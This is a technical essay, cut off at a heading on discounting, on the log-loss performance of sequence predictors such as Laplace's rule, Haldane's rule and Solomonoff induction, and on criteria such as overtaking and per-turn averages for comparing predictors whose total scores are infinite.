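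The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that the low probability Laplace's rule gives to long runs "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". After ten ones, Laplace's rule gives probability 1/2 to the next eleven bits all being ones, while Haldane's gives it 23/24.

Jeffreys's complaint and the endless loss have the same source. After any $n$ ones, Laplace's rule gives probability 1/2 to another $n+1$ of them, so it loses one more bit each time the string roughly doubles in length. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (Fogel and Feder, 2025) notes that predicting a whole sequence under log loss is equivalent to compressing it without error. Laplace's rule in effect compresses a million ones to about 20 bits, roughly the length of the number one million in binary. The loss keeps growing because the code has to record the length of the run.

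Haldane's rule has finite loss on an endless string of ones, yet it loses only one bit more than Laplace's rule on any string that contains a 0. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, observes that the two rules make the same forecasts once a 0 appears. The 0 rules out the law that every symbol is 1, leaving only the half of the mixture that follows Laplace's rule. A gambler who bets by Haldane's rule at odds set by Laplace's has 501 times her stake after a thousand ones, and half her stake if a 0 ever appears.

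Haldane's rule bounds the loss only for the law it includes, so its loss on endless zeros is still infinite. Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe a version that splits the law's prior probability of 1/2 equally between "always 1" and "always 0". Each law then starts with probability 1/4, so this version loses two bits in either environment, but its loss on 101010… is still infinite.

### The condition for a finite score

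The three predictors are instances of a general rule. In an endless environment, let $d_t$ be the doubt on turn $t$, whichever bit the machine writes. The score is finite exactly when

$$d_t<1 \text{ for every } t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t<\infty.$$

A doubt of 1 makes the score minus infinity at once. For the other doubts, two inequalities settle the matter.

The first is $-\ln(1-d)\ge d$, which holds for every doubt $d$ below 1. In bits, the total loss is therefore at least $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44, times the sum of the doubts, so the loss is infinite if that sum is infinite.

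The second inequality is $-\log_2(1-d)\le 2d$ for any doubt $d$ from 0 to 1/2. It holds because the curve $-\log_2(1-d)$ bends upwards and meets the straight line $2d$ at $d=0$ and $d=1/2$, so it lies below the line in between. If the doubts have a finite sum, only finitely many can exceed 1/2. Each of those adds a finite amount to the total loss, and the remaining doubts together add at most twice their sum.

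The doubts for Haldane's rule sum to $\pi^2/6-1$, about 0.645. The inequalities place its loss between 0.93 and 1.29 bits, and its exact value is 1 bit. Laplace's doubts, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, have an infinite sum.

Changing the constant that Laplace's rule adds to its counts does not make its total loss finite, as long as the constant is positive. After $t-1$ ones, a predictor that adds $c$ to each count assigns probability $c/(t-1+2c)$ to a 0 on turn $t$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum for every positive $c$. The Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor, with $c=1/2$, has lost only 5.8 bits after a thousand ones and 10.8 after a million, but its loss also grows without limit. With $c=0$, the predictor would assign probability 1 to another 1 after seeing the first, so a single later 0 would make its loss infinite.

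If a predictor's total log loss on a sequence is finite, its loss on successive bits must approach 0, so its probability for the correct next bit converges to 1. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable on a computable sequence if its probabilities converge in this way. Reliability is a weaker condition than a finite total, because Laplace's rule is reliable on an endless string of ones even though its total loss there is infinite.

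Doubts need not shrink steadily to have a finite sum. According to Hutter, Solomonoff's mixture over all programs has a doubt of about $2^{-K(n)}$ after $n$ ones, up to a constant factor, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$. A number such as $2^{20}$ has a short program, so the doubt is much larger there than it is for most numbers of similar size. The total is still finite because the sum of $2^{-K(n)}$ is at most 1, by the same argument that bounds the sum of the machines' weights. Hutter concedes that these spikes in doubt look odd but does not find them completely absurd, since engineers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

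### The same forecasts under other losses

Whether Laplace's total is finite also depends on the loss.

| Predictor, on endless ones | Log loss in bits | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guesser | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Laplace's rule | infinite | infinite | 0.645 |
| Haldane's rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.082 |

The squared error on turn $t$ is $d_t^2$, so the total squared error of Laplace's rule is the sum of $1/(t+1)^2$, which is 0.645, the same as the total absolute error of Haldane's rule. If the predictors only had to name the more likely bit, Laplace's rule would make at most one mistake, on the first turn, when it gives both bits equal probability.

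The infinite log loss of Laplace's rule here comes from small doubts. The rule makes none of the confident mistakes that log loss is notorious for punishing. When the doubt $d$ is near zero, log loss is about $1.44d$, so halving the doubt halves the log loss, while squared error falls to a quarter.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that total squared distance never exceeds total relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In an environment without randomness, that divergence is the predictor's log loss in natural units, so a finite log loss guarantees a finite squared error. In 1978 Solomonoff stated a guarantee of finite squared error, which does not by itself imply a finite log loss.

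### An environment that tosses a coin

Soares's machines use no randomness, so they exclude an environment that tosses a fair coin on every turn. Much of the literature includes such environments. Sterkenburg, for example, considers every computable probability distribution over sequences and treats a fixed sequence as the special case of a distribution that gives it probability 1. The choice makes little difference to the mixture itself, since Hutter reports that a mixture of deterministic programs agrees with one that includes random sources, up to a constant factor.

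In a single environment, even the best possible predictor can have a total score of minus infinity. If the environment is a fair coin, the best predictor is the coin guesser, which always forecasts 1/2. It loses one bit per turn whatever the coin does, so its score after $n$ turns is $-n$. Any other forecast does worse on average because the log score is strictly proper. The coin guesser gets the same score on an endless string of ones, where all of that loss is avoidable.

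A fully informed predictor has a finite expected loss on a random source only if the randomness fades quickly enough. Suppose the source writes a 0 on turn $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, independently on each turn, and a 1 otherwise. A predictor that knows this loses about 3.6 bits on average over the whole endless string. If the source is instead a coin that lands on 1 three times in four, the informed predictor loses 0.811 bits on average every turn, so its expected total loss is infinite.

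Regret measures the loss due to ignorance, excluding the loss due to chance. Over a thousand tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses about 1,003.9 bits on average, of which 1,000 are unavoidable. Its regret against the informed predictor is therefore 3.9 bits, rising to 8.9 after a million tosses. According to Hutter, the expected regret for smooth families of sources generally grows like half the logarithm of $n$ for each unknown parameter, and a coin has one, its bias. On an endless string of ones, where the bias takes its extreme value, the regret of Laplace's rule grows twice as fast and reaches 10 bits after a thousand turns, compared with 3.9 for the fair coin.

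In an earlier paper, *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that if the informed predictor's total loss is finite, the mixture predictor's is too, and that if it is infinite, the ratio of their losses tends to 1. The theorem assumes that the loss on each turn lies between 0 and 1, so it does not cover log loss. Fogel and Feder remark that most classical results in learning theory also assume a bounded loss. Laplace's rule on the fair coin nevertheless follows the same pattern under log loss. Its regret grows without limit, but the ratio of its expected loss to the informed predictor's is already 1.004 after a thousand tosses.

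## All computable environments at once: a finite loss in each, and a total that may be infinite

Haldane's rule has finite loss on an endless string of 1s because its mixture includes the law "always 1". *Solomonoff induction* extends this approach to every string that a program can write. It is the mixture predictor for the whole set of environments in equation (2), with each Turing machine at its own weight.

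With the normalised forecast, the process of elimination that Soares describes runs as follows:

1. Give each machine $M$ the weight $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$.
2. Add up the weight of the remaining machines that write a 1 next, and separately the weight of those that write a 0 next. Forecast a 1 with probability equal to the first sum divided by both together.
3. When the bit arrives, discard every machine that wrote the other bit on that turn or wrote nothing.
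4. Go back to step 2.

No program can carry this out in full, since it can't tell which silent machines will write again.

### The loss in a single environment

Suppose the bits come from machine $M$, and leave aside machines that stop. On each turn, the probability that the predictor gave to the actual bit is the fraction of the remaining weight that survives the turn. The weights start with a sum of 1, so after $n$ turns these fractions multiply to the weight still left, $\xi(M_1\ldots M_n)$. The predictor therefore loses one bit each time the remaining weight halves. But step 3 never discards $M$ itself, so the remaining weight cannot fall below $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$. Hence

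$$\text{loss after } n \text{ turns} = -\log_2 \xi(M_1\ldots M_n)\le \langle M\rangle .$$

If some machines do stop, normalising can only raise the probabilities, so the loss is still at most $\langle M\rangle$.

For a machine with a ten-bit description, the predictor loses at most ten bits over the entire infinite string. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen on at most ten turns. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* similarly limits the sum of the doubts to the environment's complexity times $\ln 2$, or about 6.9 for ten bits. The loss may be smaller, because the weights of machines that write the same string are added together. Four ten-bit machines with the same output have a total weight of 1/256, which limits the loss to eight bits.

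The bound doesn't determine when the loss occurs. For example, a machine that writes $2^{1000}$ ones and then zeros has a short description. Long before the first 0, the predictor assigns almost all its probability to another 1, so most of its loss occurs at the switch to zeros.

### A bound that holds on every string

Sterkenburg proves a more general version, in which the members of the mixture can be any countable set of predictors and the data can be any string at all. Let $w_i$ be the weight of member $i$ and $\mu_i(x)$ the probability it gives to the string $x$. The mixture's probability $\xi(x)$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is $w_i\mu_i(x)$. So the regret of the mixture predictor against member $i$ is

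$$\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{w_i\,\mu_i(x)}\;=\;-\log_2 w_i .$$

For example, if Laplace's rule belongs to the mixture with weight 1/1024, the mixture predictor's cumulative loss never exceeds that of Laplace's rule by more than ten bits. The earlier bound is the special case in which member $i$ assigns probability 1 to every bit that $M$ writes, so its own loss is zero.

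The inequality holds wherever the string came from. On a sequence that no program could generate, the mixture predictor may do badly, but no member of the mixture can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail but argued that it would succeed if any method did.

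A stronger form of that claim, that the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct bits whenever some member's do, is false, as Sterkenburg notes. A member's forecasts can converge while its total loss is infinite, as happens with Laplace's rule on an endless sequence of ones. The mixture's cumulative loss can stay within a few bits of such a member's without the mixture's own forecasts converging.

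### Solomonoff's theorem of 1978

Solomonoff's best-known guarantee is about random sources. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restated it thirty years after he first published it. Let $\mu$ be a computable source that gives each bit some probability, and let $P'$ be the normalised mixture over all such sources. Then there is a positive constant $c$ such that $P'(x)\ge c\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$, and

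$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(P'(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\Big)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1c\;\approx\;\tfrac12K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the string of bits before turn $t$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound also holds for an infinite sequence.

The sum counts one squared difference per turn, between the two probabilities of a 1. The squared difference between the two probabilities of a 0 is equal, so counting both would double the bound to $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Solomonoff uses this form when he extends the theorem to a three-symbol alphabet and sums over all the symbols.

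The theorem follows from the previous section's inequality, $P'(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$, which implies that the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x)/P'(x))$ is at most $\ln(1/c)$. By the chain rule, this expected value is the sum of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergences on each turn. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence between forecasts $a$ and $b$ for a single bit is at least $2(a-b)^2$ in natural units. Dividing by 2 gives the theorem. Solomonoff remarks that the proof also bounds the divergence itself, which is the stronger result.

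If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the bound is about 34.7. A forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,470, no matter how long the sequence is.

Solomonoff concludes that the errors must fall faster than $1/n$. That is a little too strong, because a finite sum allows rare exceptions. If the squared error were $1/k^2$ on turn $2^k$ and zero on all other turns, the sum would be finite, but for large $k$ the squared error on turn $n = 2^k$ would be far above $1/n$.

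He also addresses the worry that a change of subject could violate a bound that never grows. Suppose a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and then the questions switch to linguistics. The errors may jump, and the bound allows for this because it depends on the length of the shortest description of everything the source will ever do. A source that deals with both subjects has a much longer description, and so a looser bound, than one that deals only with algebra. His example concerns a related theorem about questions and answers, but the reasoning is the same.

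### A code that keeps the total finite

Solomonoff induction has a finite loss in every environment of equation (2). Whether its total score is finite is a separate question, since the total adds up infinitely many environments. The loss in $M$ is at most $\langle M\rangle$, so the total score is at least

$$-\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,\langle M\rangle .$$

This is minus the average description length of a machine drawn according to the weights. The average may be finite or infinite, depending on the code.

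We can number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, in any order, and describe machine $i$ by $\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor$ zeros followed by $i$ in binary. This description is $2\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor+1$ bits long. For instance, machine 5 has the description 00101. The number of zeros equals the number of digits after the first 1, so no description is the beginning of another.

There are $2^k$ numbers with $\lfloor\log_2 i\rfloor=k$, each with weight $2^{-(2k+1)}$, so together they weigh $2^{-(k+1)}$. Summing over $k$ gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, as Soares's footnote requires. The average length is

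$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(2k+1)\,2^{-(k+1)}=3 .$$

The best total score is therefore at least −3. For an environment drawn at random by this code, Solomonoff induction's expected total loss over all time is at most three bits, while the coin guesser's total score is minus infinity.

The code achieves this by giving most machines very little weight. Machine 1 has half the weight, and machines 2 and 3 together have another quarter, so a predictor's score depends mainly on three machines that happen to come first in the list.

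### What the invariance theorem requires

In the standard theory, a universal machine must not only have a name for every other machine but also give description lengths that don't depend much on the choice of language. The *invariance theorem* guarantees this for suitable machines. If $U$ is such a machine and $V$ is any other machine, there is a constant $b$ such that whatever $V$ can produce from a description of $L$ bits, $U$ can produce from one of at most $L+b$ bits. This is because $U$ can begin with a fixed instruction, $b$ bits long, to behave like $V$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, therefore describes $K$ as nearly independent of the machine. People disagree about how reassuring this is when the size of $b$ is unknown.

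The code above doesn't have this property. It needs 2,001 bits to describe machine number $2^{1000}$, while a language that uses the same code to encode only the exponent, 1000, needs 19 bits. This gap grows without limit as the exponent grows, so no constant bounds it.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) distinguishes several properties for which a machine might be called "universal". The weakest is that for every string, some input makes the machine produce it. A machine that copies its input to its output has this property, but on random input it produces $n$ zeros with probability only $2^{-n}$, the same probability the coin guesser gives them. A machine that always writes zeros produces them with probability 1, which is larger by a factor of $2^n$, and no constant bounds that factor as $n$ grows.

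Invariance has a consequence for the weights. Let $r$ be any computable probability distribution over machines. There is a code that describes each machine $M$ in at most $-\log_2 r(M)+2$ bits, and $U$ can use that code after a fixed instruction of $b$ bits. It follows that

$$2^{-\langle M\rangle}\ge c\cdot r(M)\quad\text{for every } M,\qquad\text{with } c=2^{-(b+2)} .$$

The weights are then said to *dominate* $r$. The constant $c$ may be tiny, but it is the same for every machine.

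Dominance conflicts with Soares's footnote that the weights must sum to 1. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, points out that weights of this kind always sum to less than 1. The footnote and the invariance theorem therefore can't both hold exactly as stated. This doesn't affect the ranking, which stays the same when all the weights are rescaled.

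### Why every total is then minus infinity

If the weights dominate every computable distribution, no predictor has a finite total score. To prove this, it is enough to find one distribution under which every predictor's average loss is infinite.

Let environment $i$ output $i$ ones and then zeros forever. Its weight $r(i)$ comes from a second code, which gives large numbers shorter codewords than the first does. It encodes the number of binary digits of $i$ with the first code, then appends the digits after the leading 1.

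| Number $i$ | Length in the first code | Length in the second code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | 28 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 79 | 50 |

The weights again sum to 1. In the first code they fall roughly like $1/i^2$, and in the second roughly like $1/(i\log^2 i)$, which is barely fast enough for the sum to be finite.

We put the $2^k$ environments with $i$ from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ in group $k$. All members of a group have the same weight, and their total weight equals that of the number $k+1$ in the first code, which is at least $1/(2(k+1)^2)$.

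Now take any predictor, computable or not, and let $a_i$ be the probability it gives to $i$ ones followed by a 0. A sequence can begin with only one of these strings, so the $a_i$ sum to at most 1. In group $k$, their average is therefore at most $2^{-k}$. Since $-\log_2$ is a convex function, the average loss in the group is at least $-\log_2 2^{-k}=k$ bits. The whole group then contributes at least

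$$\frac{k}{2(k+1)^2}$$

bits to the predictor's weighted loss. For large $k$ this is close to $1/(2k)$, and the sum of $1/k$ is infinite.

With dominating weights, each of these environments has at least $c$ times the weight used here, so their total weighted loss is still infinite. The other environments cannot offset this loss, because no score is positive. Every predictor's total score is therefore minus infinity, including Solomonoff induction's. Its loss in environment $i$ is only about $\log_2 i$ bits plus smaller terms, but the weights are large enough that the weighted losses still sum to infinity.

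This result doesn't require dominance. If environment $i$ gets number $2i$ in the second code and all the other machines get the odd numbers, the weights sum to exactly 1, environment $i$ keeps at least an eighth of the weight it had in the proof, and every total is again minus infinity. The footnote's condition therefore doesn't determine whether the total converges.

The divergence in this example is extremely slow. The argument guarantees a weighted loss of only one bit by turn $2^{20}$ (about a million), and two bits only by turn $2^{158}$. Other families of environments give larger losses. One such family has an environment for every $k$ and every string of $k$ bits, which outputs the string and then zeros forever. The $2^k$ environments for each $k$ share a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$ equally. By turn $n$, averaged over the environments for a given $k$, every predictor has lost at least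 $k$ bits if $k<n$ and at least $n$ bits otherwise. The weighted loss is then at least $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is 14.4 bits at a million turns.

### Infinite entropy

A distribution can sum to 1 and still have infinite entropy, as Baccetti and Visser (2012) show in *Infinite Shannon entropy* with weights proportional to $1/(i\ln^2 i)$. Roughly speaking, this happens when a distribution spreads arbitrarily small amounts of probability over infinitely many possibilities. They also show that if we number the possibilities from most to least probable, with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is finite exactly when the sum of $p_i\ln i$ is finite. That sum is finite for weights that fall like $1/i^2$ and infinite for weights like $1/(i\ln^2 i)$, though one more logarithm in the denominator would make it finite.

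Tadaki proves that dominating weights always fail. He considers a *universal probability*, an assignment of weights to finite strings that a program can approach from below and that dominates every other assignment of this kind. The weights $2^{-K(s)}$ are an example, and their entropy is the sum of $2^{-K(s)}K(s)$. Suppose this sum were some finite number $d$. Then the terms of the sum, divided by $d$, would themselves be weights with a sum of 1. A program can approach them from below for all but finitely many strings, so $2^{-K(s)}$ would have to dominate them. For some constant $c$, that would mean

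$$2^{-K(s)}\ge c\cdot\frac{K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}}{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K(s)\le \frac{d}{c}.$$

But only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given limit, so the sum must be infinite.

Tadaki's theorem implies that the average length of the machos' descriptions is infinite, which makes the lower bound on the best total useless. An infinite average does not by itself make the total infinite. If all the long descriptions belonged to machines that write the same endless string, a predictor could lose nothing by learning that string. The proof in the previous section therefore needs environments whose outputs differ. A more general form of Tadaki's theorem covers any infinite set of strings that a program can list. The descriptions of the machines that write $i$ ones and then zeros form such a set, so their share of the sum is already infinite, and the theorem gives a second proof that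 every total is minus infinity.

### Coin tosses, and machines that read random bits

If none of Soares's machines ever stops and the data come from a fair coin, the mixture predictor's regret against the coin guesser grows without limit, with probability 1.

A betting argument shows why. A gambler divides one unit of money among the environments in proportion to their weights and bets each share, at even odds, on the coin flips its environment predicts. A share doubles with each correct prediction and is lost at the first wrong one. After the string $x$ of $n$ bits she has $2^n\xi(x)$ units, and the predictor's regret is minus the base-2 logarithm of that amount. Some finite set of environments holds all but a millionth of the weight. With probability 1, each of them will eventually mispredict a flip, so she loses all the money she bet on them. The rest of her money started as a millionth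 of a unit, and in a fair game the chance that it ever grows a thousandfold is at most 1 in 1,000. So with probability at least 0.999, her total eventually falls below a thousandth of a unit and stays there, which means a regret of more than 9.9 bits. Repeating the argument with ever smaller fractions shows that her money tends to zero.

The growth can be slow. Among the environments that write $k$ arbitrary bits and then zeros, only those with $k\ge n$ can write a string of $n$ bits that ends in a 1. With the weights given above, their weights add up to $1/n$, so the mixture gives any such string a probability of exactly $2^{-n}/n$. The regret is therefore $\log_2 n$, or about 20 bits after a million tosses.

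Machines that stop can change the result. If the same environments stopped after their $k$ bits instead of writing zeros, 1 and 0 would have equal weight after every history, so the normalised mixture would forecast 1/2 on every turn and have no regret.

The *Solomonoff–Levin mixture* handles coin tosses in another way. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, put it on a rigorous footing around 1970. Its universal machine has an input tape filled with random bits, and the mixture gives $x$ the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

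$$\lambda_U(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|} .$$

The sum runs over every input $p$, of $|p|$ bits, that makes $U$ write $x$, possibly followed by more, but would not do so without its last bit. Sterkenburg gives a theorem that such mixtures are the same as weighted averages over all semimeasures that a program can approach from below. Semimeasures are needed because a machine may read on forever without writing more. Leaving those machines out would give a class that does not contain its own mixture, since a mixture that dominates every computable probability distribution cannot itself be computable. The wider class of semimeasures does contain mixtures that dominate all its members.

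This mixture has bounded regret on coin tosses because one of its machines copies its input. If an instruction of $b$ bits makes $U$ copy the rest of its tape, then $\lambda_U(x)\ge 2^{-b}\cdot 2^{-n}$ for every string $x$ of $n$ bits, and the regret against the coin guesser never exceeds $b$ bits. The instruction has to describe only the copying, because the input tape supplies the tosses. Without input, each infinite sequence of tosses would need its own machine, and a countable set of machines would cover almost none of them. Hutter's finding that deterministic programs and random sources yield the same mixture, up to a constant factor, applies to programs that read an endless tape of coin tosses.

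The distinction matters for Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, which he states for a machine with random input. Soares cites the theorem for a predictor defined with machines that take no input. The proof requires a positive constant $c$ such that the mixture gives every string at least $c$ times the probability that the source gives it. For a fair coin and deterministic machines that never stop, no such constant exists, because $2^n\xi(x)$ gets arbitrarily close to zero for some strings $x$ of length $n$.

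Including random sources adds little loss when the environment turns out to be deterministic. To see this, suppose a machine reads its input until it has the description of one of Soares's machines, and then runs the machine described. When its input is random bits, it writes each string with exactly the probability that Soares's mixture gives it. If $U$ can imitate this machine after an instruction of $b'$ bits, the Solomonoff–Levin predictor's log loss on any string exceeds that of Soares's mixture by at most $b'$ bits. If no environment stops, its shortfall in Soares's problem is therefore at most $b'$ bits at every horizon.

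## Two predictors whose totals are both minus infinity: how they can still be compared

Under weights that dominate every computable distribution, every predictor's total score is minus infinity. Soares's footnote nevertheless calls the score useful for comparing agents. Subtracting one infinite total from another can't supply the comparison, because minus infinity less minus infinity could stand for any number. The way out is to change the order of the steps: stop at horizon $n$, subtract, and only then let $n$ grow. Call the result the *lead* of predictor $A$ over predictor $B$:

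$$L_n(A,B)=SI_n(A)-SI_n(B).$$

When the lead is negative, $B$ is ahead.

This works only if both totals are finite at every horizon, as they are for predictors that never assign a probability of 0 or 1. For example, Laplace's rule gives every string of $n$ bits a probability of at least $2^{-n}/(n+1)$, so its total at a horizon of ten is at least −13.5.

If a predictor assigns probability 0 or 1 to the next bit after some history, its total drops to minus infinity at a finite horizon, because some machine writes the bit it ruled out. If its rival never does this, the rival is ahead from that turn on. If both do it, the lead becomes meaningless again once both totals are minus infinity.

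Suppose a copy of the mixture predictor forecasts 1/2 on the first turn and agrees with the original on every later turn. Suppose also that every machine writes at least one bit, and that those that begin with a 1 have three quarters of the weight, as in the four-environment example. On the first turn, the copy loses 1 bit and the mixture predictor loses 0.811 bits on average. Their losses are the same after that, so the mixture predictor leads by an average of 0.189 bits at every horizon, even if both totals fall without limit.

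### The total at a chosen horizon, and the limit of the shortfall

The simplest method is to pick one horizon and compare the totals there. This ranks any two predictors whose totals are finite at that horizon, but it ignores every later turn, and the ranking can depend on the horizon chosen. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with two agents. One earns a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores, then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles their totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads after that. A horizon is natural when the length of the run is known, but Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that it often isn't, because how long people run a system may depend on how well it is doing.

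The shortfall removes some of this dependence. The best possible total at horizon $n$ is the same for both predictors, so it cancels when we subtract, and $A$'s lead over $B$ is $B$'s shortfall minus $A$'s. Each further turn adds a sum of nonnegative divergences between forecasts to a predictor's shortfall, so the shortfall never decreases and has a limit, finite or infinite. Li and Teng define the divergence over an endless sequence as this limit.

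If two predictors' shortfalls both have finite limits, those limits determine the comparison exactly. For example, the limit is 0.189 bits for the copy that opens with 1/2 and 0 for the mixture predictor. A predictor with a finite limit also beats one with an infinite limit, because its lead grows without bound. The method cannot compare two predictors whose shortfalls are both infinite, and many familiar predictors have infinite shortfalls. Li and Teng prove a bound for environments that never stop, which implies that a predictor with a finite shortfall has a finite loss in each such environment. The coin guesser and Laplace's rule both lose infinitely many bits on an endless string of ones, so their shortfalls are infinite.

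### Ahead from some turn on

The *overtaking rule* can rank two predictors even when both totals are minus infinity. It ranks $A$ above $B$ if $A$ stays ahead from some turn $N$ on, that is, if $L_n(A,B)>0$ for every $n \ge N$.

Suppose the only environment is an endless string of ones. Predictor A assigns probability 1/2 to a one on each of the first five turns and probability 1 on every turn after that. Predictor B assigns probability 1/2 to a one on turns 10, 20, 30 and so on, and probability 1 on all the others. A loses five bits in total, and B loses one bit every ten turns.

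| Horizon | Bits lost by A | Bits lost by B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | B |
| 49 | 5 | 4 | B |
| 50 to 59 | 5 | 5 | level |
| 60 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100 | A |

Under the overtaking criterion, A is ahead from turn 60 onward. In this example, only B's total is minus infinity. If we add a second environment in which both predictors lose one bit on every turn, both totals become minus infinity. The difference between their running totals keeps its sign at every horizon and shrinks only in proportion to the first environment's weight.

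The rule also gives a verdict on the coin guesser and Laplace's rule over all environments at once, without anybody having to calculate either total. Let $w$ be the weight of one machine that writes ones for ever. In that environment Laplace's rule gains $n-\log_2(n+1)$ bits on the coin guesser. In any other it loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits to the coin guesser, by the bound given above. Hence

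$$L_n(\text{Laplace},\text{coin guesser})\;\ge\; wn-\log_2(n+1).$$

The first term eventually outgrows the second, however small $w$ is. With a weight of 1/1024, Laplace's rule is ahead from turn 15,000 at the latest. Soares's footnote needs this kind of comparison.

Economists developed the overtaking rule for plans with no final year. A paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, uses a device from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work to maximise utility over an infinite horizon without discounting. Jonsson (2017) explains the objection to discounting in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. If the rewards are the consumption of future generations, discounting gives later people less weight. Without discounting, the total is typically infinite. Belyakov (2015) uses overtaking in control theory because it covers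 both finite and infinite totals. *Treating the Future Equally* describes the usual criterion as "infinity minus infinity" and proposes comparing by ratio instead. For predictors, a ratio would hide much of what matters. If two predictors have lost 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits, the ratio is almost exactly 1, but a gambler using the better one would have about a million times as much money.

Overtaking also avoids the problem that losing one more bit makes no difference to an infinite loss. *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) finds a related effect in repeated games, where adding up the payoffs directly creates new equilibria that exist only because the sums are so large. These equilibria disappear under overtaking.

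Definitions of the rule differ on whether a lead that shrinks to zero counts as a win. Jonsson counts $A$ as at least as good as $B$ if the lower limit of the lead is at least zero. On an endless sequence of ones, a predictor that opens with 1/2 and is certain afterwards loses exactly one bit. Haldane's rule has lost less at every horizon $n$, but its lead, $\log_2\frac{n+2}{n+1}$, tends to zero. Haldane's rule therefore wins under the simple rule, but the two predictors tie under Jonsson's definition.

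In economics and control, there is often no best plan under the overtaking rule, so some authors use a weaker standard. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) uses Brock's 1970 definition, under which a path is optimal if no other path overtakes it. Prediction doesn't need the weaker standard because the mixture predictor has the best total at every horizon.

An agent's best action can depend on how far ahead it plans, because the action affects later rewards. Hutter describes an agent that may act once and receives a reward of $(k-1)/k$ if it does so on turn $k$. For any finite lifetime it should wait until the last turn, so as the lifetime grows without limit it waits forever and receives nothing. Soares has a similar complaint about AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans a fixed number of steps $h$ ahead. He imagines a button that gives a reward of $-1$ when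 pressed, $+10$ after $h$ steps and $-100$ one step later. AIXI would keep pressing it, because the penalty is always just beyond its horizon. A forecast doesn't affect the later bits, so the best forecast after a given history is the same for every horizon that includes the turn.

### The average per turn

The average method divides the lead by $n$ to get the average advantage per turn, $L_n(A,B)/n$, and takes the limit as $n$ grows. In the worked pair, A's average loss tends to 0 and B's to 0.1 bits, so A wins. Laplace's rule also beats the coin guesser over all environments, since its lead per turn has a lower limit of at least $w$.

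The method can't separate predictors when the lead grows more slowly than $n$. On an endless string of ones, Laplace's rule falls behind Haldane's only logarithmically. After a million turns the gap is almost 19 bits, or less than 0.00002 bits per turn, and in the limit the two predictors tie.

Legg and Hutter (2006) give another example of a tie in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. An environment pays 1 for one action and 0 for the other. The first agent always chooses at random. The second picks the wrong action for 100 cycles, then the right one until cycle 5,000, and then chooses at random. Legg and Hutter call the two equally successful in the limit, which is correct for the reward per cycle. But by cycle 5,000 the second agent has earned a total of 4,900, while the first has earned 2,500 on average. Both choose at random from then on, so the second agent's expected lead stays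 at 2,400 and it ranks higher under overtaking.

Averaging makes Solomonoff's problem too easy. Consider a predictor that gives half its initial weight to the coin guesser and half to Solomonoff induction. In environment $M$, it loses at most one bit more than either of them, so at most $\langle M\rangle+1$ bits and also at most $n+1$. Its weighted loss per turn is therefore at most

$$\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,\frac{\min(\langle M\rangle,n)+1}{n}.$$

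This tends to zero. For machines with descriptions up to some fixed length, the fraction vanishes as $n$ grows. For all the others together, it is at most twice a total weight that we can make as small as we like by raising that length. So the best average loss is zero bits per turn, even when the best total is minus infinity, and any predictor whose shortfall grows more slowly than $n$ achieves this average. One such predictor guesses 1/2 for a million turns before following the mixture. Jonsson says the standard criticism of the average is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods.

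### Discounting later turns

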